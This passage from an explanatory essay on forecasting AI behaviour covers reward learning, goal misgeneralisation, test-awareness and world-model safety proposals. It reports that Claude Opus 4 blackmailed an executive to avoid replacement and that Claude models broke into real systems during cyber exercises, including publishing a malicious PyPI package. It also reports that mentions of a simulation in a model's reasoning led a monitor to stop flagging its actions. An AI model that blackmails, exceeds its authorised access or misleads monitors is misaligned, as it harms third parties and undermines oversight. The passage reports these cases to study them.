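In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm tries to infer an expert's reward function, which scores each outcome, from the expert's behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions remain possible after unlimited observation. If the expert always acts optimally, the behaviour reveals only which actions are best. Mistakes reveal more if the expert makes worse ones less often, because their frequency then shows how much reward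 each one loses.

Even this second expert's behaviour leaves two kinds of ambiguity about the reward. One is potential shaping, which adds rewards and penalties that cancel over time, like the charges and payments in the firm's accounts. The other is redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose an action leads to result A or B with equal probability. Rewards of 10 for A and 0 for B average 5, as do rewards of 0 for A and 10 for B, so the expert behaves the same way in both cases.

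This ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same, because every reward function that fits the expert's behaviour leads to the same optimal behaviour. But if A becomes nine times as likely as B, the average is 9 with one set of rewards and 1 with the other. More extreme rewards of 123.75 for A and −113.75 for B also fit, and their average rises from 5 at even odds to 100 at the new odds. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the effects of actions have changed, for any chosen average reward, some reward function fits all the old behaviour and gives those actions that average.

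The proof requires rewards to depend on what an action leads to. If the inspector knows that rewards depend only on the current state and the action, redistribution is impossible. But this doesn't make forecasts safe, because the economists' payoffs have this form and their forecasts still fail when actions begin to lead to different states. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments, and Theorem 2 also supports this when the goal is known but the causal model is not.

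These results assume that the algorithm correctly models how the expert makes decisions. It usually doesn't when the expert is human, so inferences are likely to be worse in practice.

### Agents that learned another goal

CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In 2022, Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation, because the agents kept their skills in the new levels but used them for something their designers had not intended.

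The coin was at the end of every training level, so the agent's behaviour fitted "get the coin" and "get to the end" equally well. An inspector who assumed that the agent had learned the goal it was rewarded for would have predicted its behaviour perfectly throughout training and badly afterwards. The agent failed in this way much less often when the researchers moved the coin in a small share of the training levels.

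A few such levels may not be enough if they are very rare. If the coin is away from the end in one level in a thousand, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most 0.1% of its average reward, so training may never correct this behaviour. In 2025, Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied training methods that look for the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. They proved that an agent whose worst shortfall is low can't have this problem. In their grid worlds, existing methods of this kind were more robust than ordinary training but did not always find such an agent.

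This remedy works only when the designers can include the differences between goals in training. It is harder to apply when the relevant difference is whether the agent is in training or testing.

### Taking a situation for a test

Much of what inspectors know about language models comes from tests, but the models can often distinguish tests from real use. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models did this far better than chance when given transcripts of both. If a model acts differently when it classifies a situation as real use, a record of its tests lacks the cases that matter, as the medical AI's record did.

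Also in 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email, from which the models learned that an executive was about to replace them and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. These figures alone don't show that the model's belief about the situation caused the difference, since it might have chosen the conclusion that suited what it was already going to do. Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI provided better evidence in the same year by editing models' written reasoning. Models took fewer covert actions when the reasoning mentioned a test, and more when the researchers removed such remarks.

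In both studies, models behaved better when they thought the situation was a test. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026, however, models behaved worse when they called the situation a simulation. An inspector therefore can't correct for the effect by assuming that real behaviour is always somewhat worse than behaviour in tests.

### Real systems described as simulated

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. In a September report, Anthropic added a fourth incident and examined the first three in depth. The models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

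In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that leaked from one of them to enter a security company's live database. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the environment was a simulation.

In July, Anthropic had accepted this explanation. In the September report, the company withdrew that judgement and conceded that it had relied too heavily on the model's stated beliefs. When researchers showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement in about 1% of its steps.

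The researchers also replayed the incident from chosen points with edited evidence. When they strengthened the signs of a real system just before the model committed to the PyPI plan, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but its actions hardly changed. It abandoned the original route only when the output included a line explicitly stating that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of replays.

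This is strong evidence that the model's stated belief was a poor guide to its choices at that point, though it doesn't settle what the model believed. Tools for reading its internal signals suggested that it sometimes had unstated doubts, but Anthropic treats those results as weak.

The other models responded to different things. An unreleased research model stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company. When the researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. It always stopped when they added a statement to its reasoning that the target was real, and never stopped when they added one that the internet was simulated.

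Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, knew that it was attacking a real company, which had almost the same name as the fictional one, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It interacted with the company's site in about two thirds of replays, with or without added evidence that the company was real. A notice that access was not permitted cut that share to 23%, and a firmer message from the operator cut it to zero. An inspector trying to forecast this model's behaviour needed to know what it believed was authorised, since its belief about whether the target was real did not help predict what it would do.

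Recent events in a run also affected behaviour. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if it had taken three more steps since the reminder. A model with the same instructions can therefore behave differently depending on what it has just done, so an inspector needs the history of the run as well as a description of the situation.

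Stated beliefs can mislead automated monitors too. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions when it had no access to the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it did. The reasoning referred to a simulation, which led the system to conclude that no real harm was involved.

Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how serious the problem was. None had paired an exercise that had no permitted solution with mixed signs about whether the environment was real. The company has since built simulated versions of such exercises, with an automated examiner that tries to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right in these runs, so the results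 can't show whether the models would hold back on the real internet or wrongly conclude that it was simulated too.

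## Proposals to build AI on explicit world models

In each of these incidents, investigators had to infer a model's beliefs from its actions, its written reasoning and its responses to edited evidence. Two research programmes aim to make this easier by building AI around a world model that people can read. One would use the world model to check an AI system's outputs before they take effect. The other would build an AI that models the world and answers questions about it, but doesn't act.

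### Proofs that hold inside a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper led by David Dalrymple and Joar Skalse, proposes pairing an AI system with three components. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a guarantee that, according to the world model, the outputs meet the specification. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

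For the delivery robot, the world model might include the bridge's load limit and the weight of the traffic on it. The specification might require that the chance of the robot overloading the bridge stays below one in a million per trip. The verifier checks each route the robot proposes, and the robot drives only those that pass.

The AI that proposes the routes can be a network that nobody understands, so this design does not need the second step of the argument for predictable agents, which is that the agent uses its model to choose what to do. But the inspector also learns less, because the guarantee only rules out the overloaded bridge and he still can't tell which of the permitted roads the robot will take. In Bellot and colleagues' terms, the robot is weakly predictable.

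People are the hardest part of the world to model. The paper concedes that a readable and highly accurate model of human behaviour may be impossible. It suggests listing a set of things a person might do and having the verifier check all of them. If the set includes stepping into the road, the robot has to be safe in that case. A wider set makes the model harder to refute, but the robot may have to slow down for every pedestrian.

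The guarantee is only as good as the model. Suppose the specification covers n steps, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. If the verifier has proved that the robot meets the specification in the model, the probability that it does so in the real world is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in a thousand, this is 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. The paper suggests that developers could approve a system for a limited period and verify it again before the next one. That helps only if somebody finds and corrects the model's errors between periods, because otherwise the figure for ten 100-step periods is still 37%. The proof doesn't give a value for ε. Developers have to estimate it, probably from the model's past accuracy, and that estimate can be far too low after the environment changes.

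### A predictor that keeps several theories

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI. One part generates causal theories that could explain the data and gives each a weight. The other, a neural network called the inference machine, answers questions with a probability averaged over the theories.

A theory's weight is proportional to how well it fits the data, multiplied by a prior that shrinks exponentially with the theory's length. Suppose sensors on the bridge record an unusual vibration. Theory A is that traffic caused it, and theory B is that a crack did. Both fit the data equally, but B takes three more bits to write down. If the prior halves with each extra bit, B gets an eighth of A's weight, or a ninth of the total. If B implies a 45% chance that a heavy robot will damage the bridge and A implies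 none, Scientist AI would put the risk at 5%, while a system that had settled on the more likely theory would put it at zero.

The 5% depends partly on the language used to write the theories. In a language where B is as short as A, the risk would be 22.5%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that how to choose the language is an important question.

The same approach would change what the medical AI reports in the example where two internal models fitted the same patients but recommended different treatments. If Scientist AI gave the models equal weight, it would report success rates of 60% for treatment 1 and 50% for treatment 0. A doctor would be unlikely to mistake these figures for certainty, but they depend on the weights, because the patient records still can't show which model is right.

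Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to have no goals and to act only by answering questions. Its answers can still change the world, so they suggest asking for predictions about a world in which the system has no influence. This removes any incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts, but it can also make the forecasts wrong. In the example of the website whose forecasts keep drivers away from the bridge, the delay is 30 minutes minus half the forecast. The correct prediction for a world without the forecast is 30 minutes, but if the website publishes that prediction, the delay will be 15 minutes.

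Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action causes harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high. Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent, because otherwise the agent might find ways around it. They also warn that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to achieve a goal and carrying out its answers.

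### Where the programmes stand

At the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, Dalrymple set up a programme based on the first proposal. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has a budget of £59 million. The original plan was to show that AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

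The programme has since changed course twice. ARIA first cancelled plans to fund a team to develop specialised AI for this work, and moved the £18 million to tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so quickly that many of the necessary abilities would soon be available anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned funding call for applications that combine software with physical systems, and turned to cybersecurity.

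Nora Ammann, the current director, set out the new plan in May 2026. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme now aims to make society more resilient because international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

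Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start. An earlier American programme, HACMS, showed that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks by testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. But verifying a program requires an unusually small world model, covering what the code does, what inputs it can receive and what an attacker can do. Success in cybersecurity would be weak evidence that anyone can write an adequate model of a city or an economy.

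A project on pharmaceutical supply chains comes closest to a demonstration outside software. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and is now developing and testing applications with companies. Ammann lists macroeconomics as a possible later use, and suggests that verification in such fields may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A consistent economic model can still be wrong about how people will respond to a new policy.

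According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched LawZero, the organisation developing Scientist AI, in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. In mid-2026, LawZero published a formal argument that the predictor will not develop hidden goals. The argument rests on assumptions and doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes. Honest mistakes are the main worry after the environment changes, because even a predictor without goals may then have the wrong theory.

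Scientist AI was still in development in July 2026, judging by LawZero's (2026) statement that computing resources NVIDIA donated that month were essential for training and evaluating core components at scale. When Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, researchers had used the underlying methods only on specialised theories short enough for fairly small networks to generate.

### What an inspector gains from a readable model

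An inspector who reads a robot's model before the robot leaves for a new city can see that it has no variable for bridge permits. With an unreadable network, the inspector might discover this only when the robot got a fine. However, the equations don't indicate that a variable is missing, so the inspector must already know about permits. Ammann expects this kind of auditing to matter more as AI takes over finding proofs, because the remaining risk will lie mostly in the specifications and assumptions. Zou (2026) points out in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that current world models often leave operating assumptions and safety limits outside the model.

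A readable model also lets the owner replace a single equation. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) describes a type of model designed for such changes. Such a model lists the variables, the decisions, the payoffs and the limits on each decision, and it can leave some inputs unspecified. An inspector could leave the toll unspecified and calculate the best route for every possible amount. A computer can also solve the model's parts separately, starting with the last.

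A small edit can still change behaviour elsewhere. Suppose the robot's fast morning route saves 10 minutes but uses two more units of battery, which the robot has to replace by buying charge in the afternoon. If its owner treats the price of a unit as equivalent to 3 minutes, the fast route is better by 4 minutes. If the price rises to the equivalent of 6 minutes, the slow route is better by 2. The robot then changes its morning route, even though the owner edited only the afternoon's charging price. The inspector has to solve the whole problem again to discover this, and the result is reliable only if the other equations still hold.

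In a complicated environment, an inspector may be unable to predict a planner's choice even with its model, goal and expectations. Bengio and colleagues argue that a world model can be much simpler than the system that draws conclusions from it. Their example is Go, whose rules fit on one page of code, while strong play takes a large neural network. Someone who knows the rules, and knows that AlphaGo's goal is to win, still can't predict its next move without a comparable program. The inspector of a sophisticated planner therefore also needs a copy of the planner and enough computing power to run it.

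Finally, an explicit model makes predictions that a monitor can compare with what actually happens. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends such a monitor, along with a simple backup system that takes over when the model fails, because switching off a car's controller at full speed is unsafe. Suppose the robot's model predicts bridge trips of 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and the true average rises to 35. A monitor that allows a false alarm in one test out of a thousand has about an even chance of detecting the change from 10 trips, and a 90% chance from 19. It would not detect a flood that had weakened the bridge without slowing the traffic. The backup also has to be safe in the new environment, and stopping at the roadside, which is usually safe, is dangerous if the roadside is under water.

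### Is the world too large to model?

Critics of the first proposal could object that no one can write an accurate model of anything as complicated as a society. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that the model can include its own uncertainty and needs only as much detail as the specification requires. It also argues that an AI that could carry out elaborate plans against humanity would need an accurate model of the world, so such a model must be possible. Every other approach to safety also relies on assumptions about the world, and with an explicit model those assumptions are at least written down.

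The last reply is correct, but a written assumption can still be false. The argument from dangerous AI is weaker, because it shows only that an accurate model could exist somewhere in a network, not that people could read it or prove anything about it. The point about detail is the most persuasive, because a model that only has to show that a robot won't overload a bridge can leave out nearly everything about the city.

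Even a good explicit model needs variables such as "toll" or "permit" as inputs, but a camera supplies only pixels. Gupta, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *The Essential Role of Causality in Foundation World Models for Embodied AI*, list this among the reasons why standard causal methods are hard to apply to robots. A network has to infer the variables from the image, and it may rely on a correlation to do so. If toll signs were always yellow in the first city and are blue in the second, the robot may miss the toll and enter zero into a correct equation. Gupta and colleagues recommend relying less on theoretical guarantees and more on experiments, since a robot can act and check whether its predictions come true. Experiments would reveal the misread sign, but perhaps only after the robot had paid the toll.

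Approximate reasoning also introduces correlations. Bengio and colleagues expect a system with limited computing power to favour theories that need little computation. Quantum physics applies to large molecules, but the calculations take too long, so the system would rely on chemical approximations that hold only under certain conditions. Haavelmo's table of a car's speed on a flat road had the same limitation. A system that chooses theories because they are easy to use in familiar conditions may have none that works well in a new environment.

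Bengio and colleagues reply that more computing power reliably brings the answers closer to the correct probabilities given the data and the available theories. But more computing power can't replace missing data, and the result doesn't show how large the error will be for a network of a particular size.

### When every theory is wrong

Keeping several theories protects against overconfidence only if one of them is roughly right. Suppose a system has only two theories: that the bridge jams on 10% of days, or that it jams on 30%. It gives them equal probability at first, but the true figure is 22%. After 200 days with 44 jams, the system gives the 30% theory a probability of 99.99%, because that theory fits the record much better. It then forecasts too many jams, and more data of the same kind will push that probability higher.

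Adding a theory with an adjustable probability would solve the problem in this example, but in general nobody knows which theory is missing. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to looking for every mountain on Earth with only an altimeter. They suggest starting Scientist AI with all existing scientific theories, so that it at least doesn't overlook one people have already thought of. That would not have helped forecasters who faced a new kind of economic shock. A monitor that checks whether even the best theory predicts well offers some protection, because it could detect that the system in the example predicts 60 jams in 200 days when only 44 occur.

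### Writing structure or learning it

Gupta and Imas concluded from their simulated economies that a network can learn economic structure, so researchers don't need to assume it. Others go further, arguing that general methods with more computing power usually beat hand-written knowledge. For example, chess programs that searched more deeply beat programs that relied on grandmasters' advice, and language models trained on web text outperformed systems with hand-written grammars.

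On this view, economists should train models on language as well as numbers. The Covid pandemic happened only once, and nothing in the earlier inflation figures pointed to the surge that followed it. People form their expectations from news and conversation, so a model trained on the same material might predict how they will respond to a new policy. It would first infer from the news which regime was coming, then predict what would happen in that regime. In February 2020, such a model could have used reports of a new virus to predict lockdowns, then the shortages and government spending that would follow, and then the resulting inflation.

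That chain of reasoning is easier to identify in hindsight. The same reports also supported a forecast that people would spend less and prices would fall. US consumer prices did fall that spring.

The history of AI gives good reason to expect learned models to become more accurate than hand-written ones in complicated environments. But accuracy is only the first step of the argument for predictable agents. A language model's reasoning is harder to audit than a set of equations and can vary when the same question is repeated, which makes the model's choices harder to forecast.

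### Combining the two

Both proposals already use learning to build or apply explicit models. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that language models could write world models as computer programs, much as Lehrach and colleagues had them do for games. If a planner then uses the program to choose its actions, the inspector can read, edit and run it. The remaining difficulty is making sure the program is accurate.

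Scientist AI would use its theories to generate artificial data for training the inference machine, including data on situations too rare to appear in real records. Training on such data can make a network much more accurate under a new policy, as it did in Xu's experiments. But after training, the network encodes the structure in a form that people may be unable to read. An owner who wants to change one equation has to generate new data and retrain the network.

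Developers can also use structure to limit what a learned system does. Suppose a neural network controls a power grid and must return the frequency to normal after a disturbance. If some measure of the distance from normal shrinks by at least 1% at every step, from every state the grid can reach, the frequency is certain to recover. Ammann's programme would use AI to search for such measures, because checking one is much easier than finding it. When engineers connect a new wind farm, they have to repeat the check with the new equations, but they may not need to retrain the controller. If the check succeeds and the equations are right, an inspector knows that the frequency will recover, but not which power stations the controller will use.
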